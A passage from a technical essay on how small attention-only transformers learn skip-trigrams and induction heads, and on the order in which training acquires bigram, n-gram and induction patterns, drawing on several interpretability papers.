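| [1] | yes | +5 to [4] | 0 | +5 to [4] | 0.93 |
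| [1] | no | +5 to [4] | −5 to [4] | 0 | 0.08 |
| [2] | yes | +5 to [5] | 0 | +5 to [5] | 0.93 |
| [2] | no | +5 to [5] | −5 to [5] | 0 | 0.08 |

When [0] is absent, all 12 tokens are equally likely, which is correct for random data. The algorithm works because the current token identifies which output to predict, and the shared source [0] only has to draw head 1's attention away. A third pattern, such as [0] … [3] → [6], would need new table entries but no new head.

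The same trick would remove the "in bay" error. One head could raise "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", and a second could cancel this unless "keep" has appeared. So two heads can avoid these errors if one uses competition for attention as a switch. In an ordinary one-layer model, one head might be enough, because Head 0 uses only the current token and the direct path could replace it, within the limits that rank sets. The toy models' trivial embeddings and unembeddings probably ruled this out.

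This arrangement cannot switch on different groups of patterns separately, because a head has only one set of attention weights for each destination. If a second source, "hold", also drew head 1's attention away, it would switch on both "in mind" and "at bay", whether or not those phrases go with "hold".

Trained models divide the work less neatly than the algorithm does. Anthropic found that each of the two heads handles some of the skip-trigrams. The researchers were no longer sure that "superposition" was the best word for their example, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in a vector space. There are more skip-trigrams than heads, so the model seemed to hold more patterns than it had room for. But the patterns can also be described as one rule, "predict the current token's partner if [0] has appeared", which fits in two heads.

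In a later replication, another group trained a model with four heads on five patterns of this kind. For each pattern, they removed the output of some heads and checked whether the model still made the prediction. One head was enough for each of four patterns, but the fifth needed all four heads. The group then trained a replacement layer with eight heads and a penalty for having several heads active on the same pair of positions. In this layer, each pattern depended on one head. The new layer is easier to read, but the group didn't work out how the original model had spread the fifth pattern over its heads.

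### Heads with opposite preferences

Another pair of researchers designed a task in which the destination stays fixed and the answer depends on two earlier tokens. The input consists of numbers from 0 to 11, where 1 to 4 are signals and 5 to 11 are noise. At 0, the model must name the pair of signals that appeared earlier. There are ten possible pairs, counting repeats such as (4, 4) and ignoring order. The researchers trained a one-layer attention-only model with two heads, and it solved the task perfectly.

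Each head had learned a strict order of preference among the signals:

| Head | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Head 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Each head attends almost entirely to whichever signal in the text is highest in its ranking. The two heads have opposite rankings, so when the text contains two different signals, each head attends to a different one.

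Suppose that the signals are 3 and 4. Head 0 attends to 3, which can happen only if there is no 2, so it raises the pairs that contain a 3, except for (2, 3). Head 1 attends to 4, which can happen only if there is no 1, so it raises the pairs that contain a 4, except for (1, 4):

- Head 0 raises (1, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 4).
- Head 1 raises (2, 4), (3, 4) and (4, 4).

Only (3, 4) gets a boost from both heads. A head's output carries information about tokens it isn't attending to, because it attends to a low-ranked signal only when the higher-ranked ones are absent. If head 0 attends to 1, its lowest-ranked signal, both signals must be 1.

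The researchers presented this as a second kind of superposition across heads. A detailed criticism pointed out that one head can solve the task without any of this. It attends equally to all the signals, and each signal adds 3 to its own double and 2 to every other pair that contains it. For signals 3 and 4, before averaging, the contributions add up to

- (3, 4): 2 + 2 = 4
- (3, 3) and (4, 4): 3 each
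- other pairs with a 3 or a 4: 2 each

The correct pair gets the highest score. If 3 appears twice, (3, 3) gets 6 and the other pairs containing a 3 get 4. Because these scores are fixed, a sum of skip-trigrams is enough. The head's internal vectors need at least four dimensions to keep the four signals separate, and the heads in this model had five. According to the critic, the model was splitting one simple computation between two heads rather than fitting more features into a space than it has dimensions.

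One of the researchers largely accepted the criticism and said that the word "superposition" had been too loose. But the model had still learned the reversed preferences when a simpler solution was available. It also solved the task when each head's vectors had only one number, where the simpler solution no longer works. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce competition, though not that the task requires it. The first point matters more for whether skip-trigrams describe trained models well.

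### One layer and the indirect-object task

Adhikari trained two-headed models to output whichever of two names appeared only once. They were presented as a further example of one layer doing more than skip-grams can. The task is a simplified version of completing "When John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Every sequence consists of a start marker, three names and a middle marker, in that order. The names come from a set of six, and the residual stream has only eight dimensions.

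The fixed template makes the main result weaker evidence than it seems. If scores can depend on position, a simple sum solves the task. A name gets 2 points for appearing first or second in the list of names and loses 1 point for appearing third. The name that appears once then ends up with 2 points, the repeated name with 1, and the others with 0.

A single head can't do this, because it would have to raise a name's logit at one position and lower it at another. Its OV circuit gives a name the same effect wherever it appears, and attention weights can't reverse that effect because they are never negative. The failure of Adhikari's one-head model is therefore stronger evidence of the limits of one head than of the limits of skip-trigrams.

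A less prominent result is better evidence. Adhikari also trained the two-head model without position vectors, and it still gave the correct name a probability of about 67%. Fixed scores can't come close to this without position. Since all the names play the same role, the best additive model adds the same amount, d, to a name's logit each time the name appears. The correct name then has a logit of d, the repeated name 2d and the other four 0, so the probability of the correct name is

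e^d / (e^d + e^(2d) + 4)

This is highest when e^d = 2, where it equals 0.2. The trained model was right about 70% of the time, more than three times that value, so its heads were almost certainly using competition. It still did worse than the version with position vectors, which was right 100% of the time.

### Looking for superposition in a larger model

The 2023 toy model led Anthropic to look for superposition across heads in real language models. In *Progress on Attention* (April 2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer transformer. The replacement splits the layer's work into 100,000 features, each of which moves between positions using its own weighted combination of the layer's attention patterns. A version that restricted each feature to a single head usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same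 level of error, and its features were harder to interpret.

Jermyn and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence for superposition across heads. The comparison shows that single heads are a poor unit of description for that layer but, as with the toy model, it doesn't show whether the heads are fitting in extra features or carrying out a rule nobody has recognized yet. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from the same hypothesis and replace an attention layer with thousands of much smaller heads, each of which writes in a single direction and is active only occasionally.

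Jermyn and colleagues also found little evidence in the 18-layer model that skip-trigrams are a natural category. A skip-trigram needs to move only one number from source to destination, while general copying needs many. If these were two distinct types of behaviour, features that share an attention pattern should form many small groups and a few large ones, but the researchers found a smooth range of group sizes.

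None of these replacement features explained why a head attends where it does. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, for instance, much of the interesting computation is choosing which option to attend to. Kamath and colleagues addressed that problem three months later, in the work that includes the "Aunt Sally" example.

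## What a second attention layer adds

In a one-layer model, a head scores an earlier token using only that token, the current token and their positions, so the score can't depend on which token came just before the earlier one. A second layer removes this limit because its heads read a residual stream that already contains the outputs of the first layer's heads.

If the second-layer heads ignored those outputs, they would read only token embeddings. The model would then be a one-layer model with extra heads, as Elhage and colleagues point out, and could store more skip-trigrams but do nothing new in kind. They call the use of earlier heads' outputs composition, and distinguish three kinds:

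- **Query composition:** what a first-layer head wrote at the destination changes where the second-layer head attends.
- **Key composition:** what a first-layer head wrote at a source changes how much attention that source gets.
- **Value composition:** what a first-layer head wrote at a source changes the information that the second-layer head moves from there.

In value composition, one head moves information that another head has already moved. If one head moves information from position 3 to position 7 and another moves it from 7 to 12, together they act like a single head that attends from 12 to 3. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, such pairs had little effect on the loss, while key composition mattered much more.

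### The induction head

Small two-layer models seem to use composition mainly to build induction heads. Elhage and colleagues illustrate them with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". If "Mr Dursley" appears near the start of a text and the text later reaches "Mr D", the next token should be "urs".

A first-layer head attends to the previous token at every position and adds information about it to the residual stream:

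| Position | Token | What the first-layer head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Mr | start marker |
| 3 | D | Mr |
| 4 | urs | D |
| 5 | ley | urs |
| … | … | … |
| 21 | D | Mr |

At position 21, a second-layer head makes its query from the current token, "D". It makes its keys from the information in the last column, so the matching key is at position 4. The head attends there and copies the token, which raises the logit of "urs". Once "urs" is the current token, the same head attends to position 5 and raises the logit of "ley".

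In symbols, let e_j be the embedding of the token at position j, and let P be the product W_O W_V of the first-layer head. If that head puts all its attention on the previous token, and the other heads are left out, the residual stream after the first layer is

x_j = e_j + P e_{j−1}

If the second-layer query uses only the current token's embedding, the attention score from position i to position j is

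e_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j = e_i^T W_Q^T W_K e_j + e_i^T W_Q^T W_K P e_{j−1}

where W_Q and W_K belong to the second-layer head. The term with e_j is an ordinary QK circuit. The term with e_{j−1} compares the current token with the token before the source, which no head in a one-layer model can do. It gives a head that matches identical tokens if the table W_E^T W_Q^T W_K P W_E has large entries on its diagonal and small ones elsewhere.

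Suppose, using invented numbers, that the match at position 4 scores 8 and the 20 other positions score 0. Position 4 then gets a weight of 2,981/3,001, or 0.993. If the OV entry from "urs" to itself is 5, the head adds 4.97 to the logit of "urs" and multiplies its odds by about 140. When the current token hasn't appeared before, trained induction heads attend to the start marker and add almost nothing.

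A one-layer copying head can also make "urs" more likely after "D", but only if it has learned from the training data that "urs" is plausible there. An induction head only needs each token to match itself, so it also works for names that never appeared in training, unlike the one-layer imitation with "R" and "alph".

Induction heads make mistakes too, when a text doesn't repeat itself. In *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of a model saved before and after its induction heads formed. The later version was better at predicting most of the repeated phrases but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter".

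### Checking the mechanism

A head that seems to repeat "Dursley" might just be copying plausible tokens. To rule this out, Elhage and colleagues drew a sequence of tokens at random from the vocabulary and repeated it three times. Knowing which tokens usually follow others is useless on such text. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in an earlier repetition.

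The weights support the same conclusion. Elhage and colleagues applied their eigenvalue test for copying to each head's OV circuit and to the matching term in its attention scores. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues on both, as expected if they match identical tokens and then copy. The researchers had noticed these heads because of their large key composition, but a large term could just as well have had negative eigenvalues, so the test isn't circular.

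If this mechanism is right, the first-layer heads should affect the prediction through the second layer, not by changing the logits directly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tested this in a small model trained on an in-context learning task. It removed the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the final prediction while holding the second layer's attention patterns and values fixed. Accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%.

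Elhage and colleagues had to revise one part of their account. Their original diagram of composition in the two-layer model showed only key composition between the induction heads and a single first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token. They therefore concluded that most of the other heads were roughly a larger collection of skip-trigrams.

The software error with the Frobenius norm made the diagram wrong. The software had measured how much an induction head's query draws on the directions a first-layer head writes to, rather than composition in general. Induction heads need this overlap to match the current token against the predecessors of earlier tokens, so the faulty measure picked out induction and hid other composition.

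The corrected diagram shows more composition, but the basic mechanism is the same. The previous-token head is as important as before, and two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. This could let them match a longer phrase, such as "Mr D" instead of just "D".

### One-layer models in experiments

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by subtracting a model's average loss on the 500th token of a text from its average loss on the 50th. A large difference means the model uses the extra context well. In models with two or more layers, the difference jumped early in training from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed at the same time. A difference of 0.4 corresponds to giving the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. The one-layer model never showed the jump, formed no induction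 heads and gained little from the extra context.

One-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many ways, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to supply only the missing ingredient. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at every position with the key at the position before:

new k_j = s k_j + (1 − s) k_{j−1}

The model learns a separate value of s, between 0 and 1, for each head. A source token's key can now include information about the preceding token without help from a first-layer head. With this change, one-layer models did develop substantial in-context learning. Ordinary one-layer models therefore seem to be limited by their lack of access to the preceding token when computing keys, rather than by their depth.

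Removing heads from trained models gives more direct evidence. When Olsson and colleagues did this in small attention-only models, they found that almost all the in-context learning they measured came from the induction heads.

Artificial data makes the gap easier to measure. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) generated text from the character statistics of Shakespeare, with a vocabulary of 65 characters. In each text, a few trigger characters were always followed by a particular character, chosen at random for that text. A model could learn these pairs only from earlier in the same text. The accuracy figures cover predictions made after a pair's first appearance. A two-layer model with one head per layer was correct over 99% of the time if the triggers were the same in every text, and 95% of the time if they varied. A one-layer model reached around 55%, possibly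 because a character tied to a common trigger appears unusually often, which one layer can detect.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, went further and made every bigram specific to the text. They generated each sequence from a new Markov chain, which is a random process with its own table of bigram probabilities. With k symbols, the best estimate of the probability that j follows i is

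(c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

where N_i is the number of times that i has been followed by another symbol so far, and c_ij is the number of times that this symbol was j. If there are two symbols and B has followed A in 6 out of 8 cases, the estimate is 7/10.

Two-layer attention-only models came close to this optimum. Their first layer attended to the previous token, and their second layer spread its attention over all the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one. Averaging over those tokens gives the frequency of each, so the induction head computes bigram statistics for the current text. A one-layer model trained on the same data didn't converge to the right solution.

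*Attention with Markov* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same division. Models with two or more layers consistently learn to estimate bigram statistics from the context, while single-layer models can't form an induction head and instead store a chain's probabilities in their weights, which works only if the chain is the same in every text.

Single-layer models often fail even when the chain is the same, but for a different reason. An earlier version of the paper, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), gives a two-symbol example in which the probability of a 1 is 0.5 after a 0 and 0.2 after a 1. A one-layer model with tied embeddings got stuck predicting a 1 with probability 0.38, the overall frequency of 1s. With separate embedding and unembedding matrices, it learned the correct probabilities.

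Makkuva and colleagues prove that the tied model can represent the right answer, so this is a failure of training and not evidence about induction. They found that tying can cause the failure when a symbol is less likely after itself than after the other symbol. This may be related to how tied embeddings push tokens towards predicting themselves.

### A lower bound for one layer

Training experiments leave open whether a better-trained one-layer model could succeed. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that it would have to be large. The task is to output, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token, or a special symbol if there is no earlier copy. For a one-layer transformer with h heads, embeddings of length m and p bits of precision, they showed that

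h × m × p ≥ c n

where n is the length of the input and c is a positive constant. The result holds even with a vocabulary of three symbols. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads, a fixed embedding length and a precision that grows with log n, provided that the vocabulary is no larger than n. Making the input 1,000 times longer therefore multiplies the one-layer bound by 1,000, while the two-layer model needs only a few more bits per number.

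The proof uses sequences such as

0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?

This sequence is four pairs followed by a question mark. Each pair starts with 0, except one that starts with "?", and ends with an arbitrary bit. The correct output at the final "?" is the bit after the earlier "?", which here is 1.

In a one-layer model, the score that the final "?" gives to a bit depends only on the bit and its position, so moving the earlier "?" doesn't change it. Each head therefore summarizes the bits as a weighted average (m numbers) and a total weight (one number), and this summary is the same wherever the earlier "?" is. But moving the earlier "?" can make any of the bits the correct answer, so the summaries must together preserve every bit. They can hold roughly h × m × p bits, so this product must grow with the number of pairs.

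Most of the theorem's assumptions are weak restrictions on the one-layer model. Queries, keys and values can be any functions of a token and its position, and any function can process the attention output, so adding an MLP after attention doesn't help. The bound doesn't apply to the smeared-key models because their keys depend on two tokens.

The limit on precision is essential because, as Kozachinskiy (2024) notes in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, attention with unlimited precision could pack the entire input into the digits of a number, and a large enough MLP could then compute anything from it. He replaced the precision limit with a limit on the size of that MLP and proved similar bounds for two other tasks, though not for induction. One of them, function composition, is like induction in that the model must look up an item at a place that another part of the input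 specifies.

The theorem of Sanford and colleagues doesn't rule out induction in a one-layer model of ordinary size. Twelve heads with value vectors of 64 numbers, at 16 bits each, hold 12,288 bits, while a context of 2,048 tokens has room for only about 1,000 pairs. The theorem also covers only models that answer correctly on every input, so a smaller model could still be right most of the time. The theorem shows how the required size grows with the length of the text. The smeared-key result is better evidence for why the one-layer models in the experiments failed.

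### Matching longer phrases

An induction head that matches only "D" can't distinguish "Mr D" from "Mrs D". *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each can match the last k tokens, for any k, if the model also has MLPs and layer normalization.

The paper first gives a simpler construction with two heads in the first layer. For k = 2, one head summarizes the current token and the one before it, with weights of 1/4 and 3/4. The other summarizes the two tokens before each position in the same way. Because the weights are unequal, "A B" and "B A" have different summaries. The second layer then attends to positions where the summary of the two preceding tokens matches the summary of the latest two.

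Training may not find such a solution. When Edelman and colleagues generated sequences in which each symbol depended on the previous two, attention-only models with three heads per layer came close to the best possible loss, but those with one head per layer never did better than bigram statistics. The models had no MLPs, so this result doesn't contradict the proof.

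## The order in which training acquires these patterns

A transformer with several layers usually learns bigrams early in training and induction later, partly because some of its weights can't start learning until others have. It has room for bigrams, skip-trigrams and induction from the start, so it could learn them in any order. This differs from comparing separate models of increasing depth, where a zero-layer model can learn only bigrams, a one-layer model adds skip-trigrams, and a two-layer model adds induction.

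### Why bigrams get a head start

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, worked out what an attention-only transformer's weights look like in the first few steps of training. They simplified the model so that its weights are already tables of tokens. It has one head per layer and no embedding matrix, and the residual stream starts as the token's one-hot vector. With one layer, the logits at position i are

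logits_i = M (t_i + Σ_j A_ij V t_j)

The attention scores come from a third matrix, S, plus a term for position. Im and colleagues call M the output matrix and write it W_O, but unlike an attention head's W_O, it turns the residual stream into logits. M is therefore the direct path's table, the product MV is the OV circuit, and S is the QK circuit.

Three statistics of the training text determine how these matrices start to grow:

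- **The bigram statistic** measures how often token c directly follows token b, compared with an even spread over the vocabulary. Its value is P(b) [P(c | b) − 1/n_vocab].
- **The interchangeability statistic** measures how far two tokens tend to follow the same tokens. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, it links "happy" with "sad" and "excited".
- **The context statistic** measures how often one token appears anywhere before another. It links "fish" with "pond", "lake" and "boat".

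Suppose all the weights start at zero. Training changes each weight according to how much a small change in it would affect the loss. At first, changing V has no effect, because M multiplies V's output and M is zero. Changing S has no effect either, because it doesn't matter where a head attends if the head writes nothing. So the first step changes only M. The second step can also change V, and the third can also change S.

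The same dependence determines how fast the matrices grow. After s steps at learning rate η, M has grown in proportion to sη. The growth rate of V is proportional to M, so V grows roughly as (sη)²/2. The growth rate of S is proportional to M times V, or (sη)³/2, so S grows roughly as (sη)⁴/8. Here are the exact coefficients for s = 8 and η = 0.005, along with the theorem's limits on the error for texts of 200 tokens:

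| Matrix | First changes at | Grows roughly as | Coefficient | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output (M) | step 1 | sη | 0.04 | 0.0048 |
| Value (V) | step 2 | (sη)²/2 | 0.0007 | 0.00077 |
| Attention (S) | step 3 | (sη)⁴/8 | 0.0000002 | 0.00027 |

Each coefficient multiplies a matrix built from one or more of the three statistics. For M, the matrix is the bigram statistic alone, so the model starts out as a zero-layer model.

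For V, it is the context statistic combined with the bigram statistic. While S is close to zero, the head attends equally to all the tokens so far, and each of them makes tokens that tend to appear later in the same text more likely. An earlier "pond" raises the probability of "fish" and of words interchangeable with "fish". This pattern has the form "A … C" and doesn't depend on the current token B. The current token starts to matter when S grows, because S makes each token attend to the earlier tokens that best predict what follows it. In this theory, the full skip-trigram "A … B C" therefore comes last.

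The theorem doesn't guarantee much at these settings, so the case for the formulas rests on measurements. The error bound for V is larger than its coefficient, and the bound for S is more than a thousand times its coefficient. Even the bound for M is loose. If no bigram makes up more than 1% of the text, the bigram matrix has a norm of at most 0.1, so the predicted part of M has a norm of at most 0.004, less than the error bound of 0.0048. With three layers, the theorem covers only the first five steps.

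Im and colleagues trained a three-layer version of their model on TinyStories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. They compared the learned weights with the formulas using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices have the same proportions. They also took a trained model, removed the predicted part of one matrix at a time and measured the loss:

| Matrix | Lowest cosine similarity in 100 epochs | Loss after removal |
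|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.9985 | 8.29 |
| Value (three layers) | 0.9992 | 6.19 to 6.53 |
| Attention (three layers) | 0.9995 | 5.350 to 5.361 |

The 100 epochs (passes through the data) come to about 3,200 steps, so the formulas stay accurate for far longer than the theorem covers. The removal test used a second model, trained with a learning rate ten times higher. Its loss fell from 8.00 to 5.35, and its similarities were still at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. A loss of 5.35 means the model typically gave the right word a probability of about 1 in 210, so it was still at an early stage of learning when the run ended.

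Cosine similarity ignores size, so the first column of numbers doesn't test the growth rates. The second column fits the predicted order, since removing the output term raises the loss most and removing the attention terms barely raises it. But the heads' outputs also pass through M, so the loss of 8.29 is not due only to missing bigrams.

The theory also assumes the initial weights are zero or extremely small. At these settings, the theorem requires each matrix to have a starting norm of at most roughly a billionth. Standard models start with much larger random weights, so all their matrices can begin to change at the first step, and the head start for bigrams should be less clear-cut.

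Im and colleagues then checked whether anything similar happens in Pythia-1.4B, a standard open model with saved versions from throughout its training. Pythia has embeddings, MLPs and several heads per layer, so they couldn't compare its weights with the formulas directly. Instead, they fed in each token on its own, recorded which tokens had similar vectors after each layer, and compared these similarities with the ones the formulas predict from 100,000 samples of web text.

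Early in training, the two agreed strongly in every layer. The attention weights agreed too, except in the first layer. Later the model drifted from the predictions, starting with the earlier layers. Heads near the middle of the network were the first to differ from each other. So the three statistics describe a standard model early in training. The comparison doesn't show that M, V and S grew at the predicted rates, or that bigrams came before the other two statistics.

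### Stages in a two-layer language model

The most direct evidence on the order comes from following one small model through training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) did this for a language model and divided its training into stages. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) used the same division for a two-layer attention-only model trained on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text:

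| Stage | What the model learns | Fewest attention layers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bigrams | 0 |
| 2 | Longer n-grams and skip n-grams | 1 |
| 3 | Previous-token heads | 1 |
| 4 | Induction heads | 2 |
| 5 | Nothing new; training converges | – |

The order matches the order in which the patterns appear as layers are added.

In the first study, the bigram stage lasted until about step 900 and the second stage until about step 6,500. To detect the second stage, the researchers set the position vectors to zero and measured the loss. Zeroing them began to affect the loss only in stage 2, as expected if the model had begun to use word order. The model also became better at predicting the last token of common n-grams than the last token of ordinary text cut to the same length.

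However, the weights for a later stage can start to form while a model's behaviour is still at the bigram or n-gram stage. During stage 2, the heads that later became previous-token and induction heads were already starting to read from and write to the same part of the residual stream, although neither the model's predictions nor its attention patterns showed any sign of induction yet.

### Why the loss stalls between stages

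Between stages of training, the loss often stays almost flat for a long time (a plateau) and then drops quickly. Edelman and colleagues saw this when they trained transformers on sequences that each had their own n-gram probabilities. On trigram data, the loss plateaued first at the level of a unigram strategy, which uses only how often each symbol has appeared, and then at the level of a bigram strategy, before reaching the trigram optimum.

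Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explained the pauses. They defined a k-gram estimator, which looks for earlier places in the sequence where the last k − 1 tokens match the current ones and averages what came next. They built a two-layer transformer that computes it. Their theorem covers data in which the next token depends on the last n − 1 tokens. When the model's weights implement a k-gram estimator with k smaller than n, the gradient of the loss is almost zero, so training slows even though a better solution exists.

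The proof starts from a formula for the gradient. For any weight, it is the average of

(predicted probability − true probability) × (effect of the weight on the log-probability)

summed over the possible next tokens. Take a case with two possible next tokens, and suppose that the current token is B. The next token is C with probability 0.9 if A came before B, and 0.1 if D did. If both cases are equally common, a bigram estimator gives C a probability of 0.5. It is 0.4 too low in the first case and 0.4 too high in the second. If changing a weight has the same effect in both cases, the two errors cancel and the gradient is zero. The gradient would be non-zero only if the weight affected the two cases differently.

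To use the token before B, the model needs a first-layer head that brings in that token and a second-layer head that compares it. In the construction of Varre and colleagues, both parts are zero at a bigram solution. Changing one has no effect while the other is zero, so neither has a gradient. The value and attention matrices of Im and colleagues change slowly at first for the same reason.

A simplified calculation shows why a plateau tends to end suddenly. Suppose the first part has strength u, the second has strength w, and each grows at a rate proportional to the other. If both start at 0.001, they grow exponentially together. The effect on the prediction depends on the product uw, which starts at one millionth. Halfway through the time it takes to reach 1, the product is only 0.001. After 90% of the time it is 0.25, so three quarters of the change happens in the last tenth.

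Varre and colleagues trained a simplified two-layer model with two first-layer heads on trigram data, using sequences of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of five. At first, both heads attended evenly to all the earlier tokens. At the next plateau in the loss, both attended to the previous token, although one head would have been enough. Then one of them switched to the token two places back, and the loss dropped to its final level. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar process, in which heads first compete for the most useful attention pattern and then specialize one after another.

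In the theorem, the gradient vanishes completely only for infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. The theorem doesn't establish that training will reach these points, how long it will stay near them, or why shorter n-grams come first. Under some further assumptions, an estimator that matches only the token two places back is also a near-stationary point, so a model could in theory stall there instead of at the ordinary bigram solution.

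These n-grams also differ from the ones a zero-layer model stores, because each sequence has its own probabilities. Reaching the bigram plateau therefore requires something like an induction head, which makes it a two-layer stage. The experiments help explain why learning comes in steps, but their unigram, bigram and trigram stages don't correspond to models with zero, one and two layers.

### The same order across sizes and architectures

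For bigger models trained on ordinary text, the broadest evidence comes from Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They tested 1,418 saved versions of language models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. Most were transformers, but they also trained Mamba and RWKV models, which process text without a transformer's attention layers.

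Researchers recorded the log-probability a model gave, at each point in training, to tens of thousands of words in web sentences that were not in its training data. They compared these values with n-gram log-probabilities from the training data, for n from 1 to 5. The correlation with unigrams peaked first, then the correlation with bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and this fall was greatest in the largest models.

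Michaelov and colleagues also predicted each model's log-probabilities from three numbers: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. They describe three phases:

1. The weight on word frequency rises sharply, and so does the weight on similarity. The weight on 5-gram probability dips slightly below zero.
2. The weight on word frequency falls, while the weight on 5-gram probability rises sharply.
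3. All the weights change more slowly and begin to settle.

At the peak of the first phase, the three numbers together explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in each model's log-probabilities. After the first 128 steps, they explained at least half of it in every model. The timing of the phases was less regular. Larger Pythia models generally reached them earlier, but the smaller of the two GPT-2 models reached them before the larger one.

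Researchers trained six models of each of three architectures, Pythia, Mamba and RWKV, on the same data in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of any two of these models had a correlation of at least 0.93. Mamba and RWKV lack the separate value and attention matrices in Im and colleagues' theory, so that theory can't fully explain why short patterns come first. The text and the task of predicting the next token probably matter more than the architecture. These models were small, though, with 130 to 169 million parameters, and were trained on about 2 billion tokens.

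In the first phase, real models also learn word frequencies before bigrams, a step missing from Im and colleagues' account. This is likely because their simplified model gives every token its own one-hot vector, so nothing it learns about what follows "the" carries over to what follows "of". In an ordinary model the embeddings overlap, so a single change can make common words more likely everywhere, which lowers the loss at almost every position.

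The early rise of similarity fits the theory better. If heads start by attending evenly to all earlier tokens and each token raises related ones, the model will favour words that fit the topic before it can use longer phrases. This explanation is only a guess, because Michaelov and colleagues measured predictions rather than weights, and the Mamba and RWKV models, which have no attention heads, show the same rise.

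None of these measurements tests skip-trigrams directly, because n-grams have no gaps and the similarity score averages over the whole context. The 5-gram figures also partly reflect shorter sequences, because the method falls back on a shorter sequence when a five-word one doesn't occur in the training data.

Without using n-grams, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) finds the shortest context for each token that gives 90% of the model's performance with the full context. On average, the more context a token needed, the later models learned to predict it, up to tokens that needed more than 256 tokens of context. This measure would count a skip-trigram with a long gap as a late pattern, even though one attention layer is enough for it, because the measure depends on how much context a prediction needs rather than how many layers.

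### Broad categories before narrow ones

Two studies from 2026 seem at first to find a different order. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) report that models learn the most abstract pattern in the data first and the most specific associations last.

The study used an artificial language with four categories of 40 words each: M, N, P and Q. Every sentence has one word from each category, in that order, plus a meaningless word at the start or end. N, P and Q are each split into halves. Words from the first half of N are followed only by words from the first half of P, and those only by words from the first half of Q. P and Q are also split into quarters, and a word from one quarter of P is followed only by one of the ten words in the matching quarter of Q.

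Wang and colleagues trained 100 transformers on this language, each with one layer, one head and embeddings of four numbers. When the next word should come from Q, the models first learned to put nearly all the probability on the 40 words of Q. Later they narrowed it to the correct half, and finally to the correct ten words. At 15,000 steps, one model ranked all 40 words of Q above every other word but mixed up the quarters, so it ranked some combinations it had never seen above ones it had seen.

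A model can learn bigrams before longer patterns and still learn the bigrams from coarse to fine. The n-gram studies measure how much context a model uses, whereas this experiment measures how finely it divides words into categories. In the experiment's language, the word from P alone determines which ten words can follow, so a bigram table contains all three levels of the pattern. With embeddings of only four numbers, the rank limit also favours learning the coarse categories first.

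The loss gives another reason for this order. The language has 170 words, so an untrained model has a loss of about 5.1. The benefit of each distinction is as follows:

| What the model knows about the next word | Loss | Reduction | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its category (40 words) | 3.7 | 1.4 | Predicting N, P and Q |
| The correct half (20 words) | 3.0 | 0.7 | Predicting P and Q |
| The correct quarter (10 words) | 2.3 | 0.7 | Predicting Q |

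The broadest distinction reduces the loss most and helps at the most positions. The narrowest one helps only with the word from Q.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the categories in all six orders that keep Q last, using ten models for each order, and found the same result. In four of these orders, another word comes between P and Q, so the model needs attention to find the correct quarter, but the current word still shows that Q comes next. For those four orders, we would expect the same result whether models learn coarse categories first or bigrams first, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

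The researchers' data don't support their stronger claim that language models certainly can't begin by learning how word fragments combine into words. Within each category all the words are equally common, so the language has no pair like "urs" and "ley" in "Dursley", which occurs far more often than the frequencies of its parts would suggest. In real text, a model might learn such a common pair before it learns the grammatical category of either part.

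### Stages on an artificial grammar

In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) studied how models learn to use the structure of a whole sentence. In his artificial grammar, a hidden symbol expands into two or three symbols, each of those expands again, and a third round produces the visible tokens. Each sentence has 8 to 27 tokens from a vocabulary of eight. The models, which had attention layers and MLPs, had to predict only the last token. Parley tested them on sentences in which every expansion produced three symbols.

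The loss again fell in steps. The first two levels follow from short calculations. After any two tokens, only about two of the eight possible tokens complete a valid group of three, so a model that knows it is completing a group of three can reach a loss of about log 2, or 0.69. But the last token could also be the second half of a pair, which allows about two other candidates, with some overlap. A model that can't tell which case it is in has a loss of about

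log 2 + ¾ log 2 = 1.21

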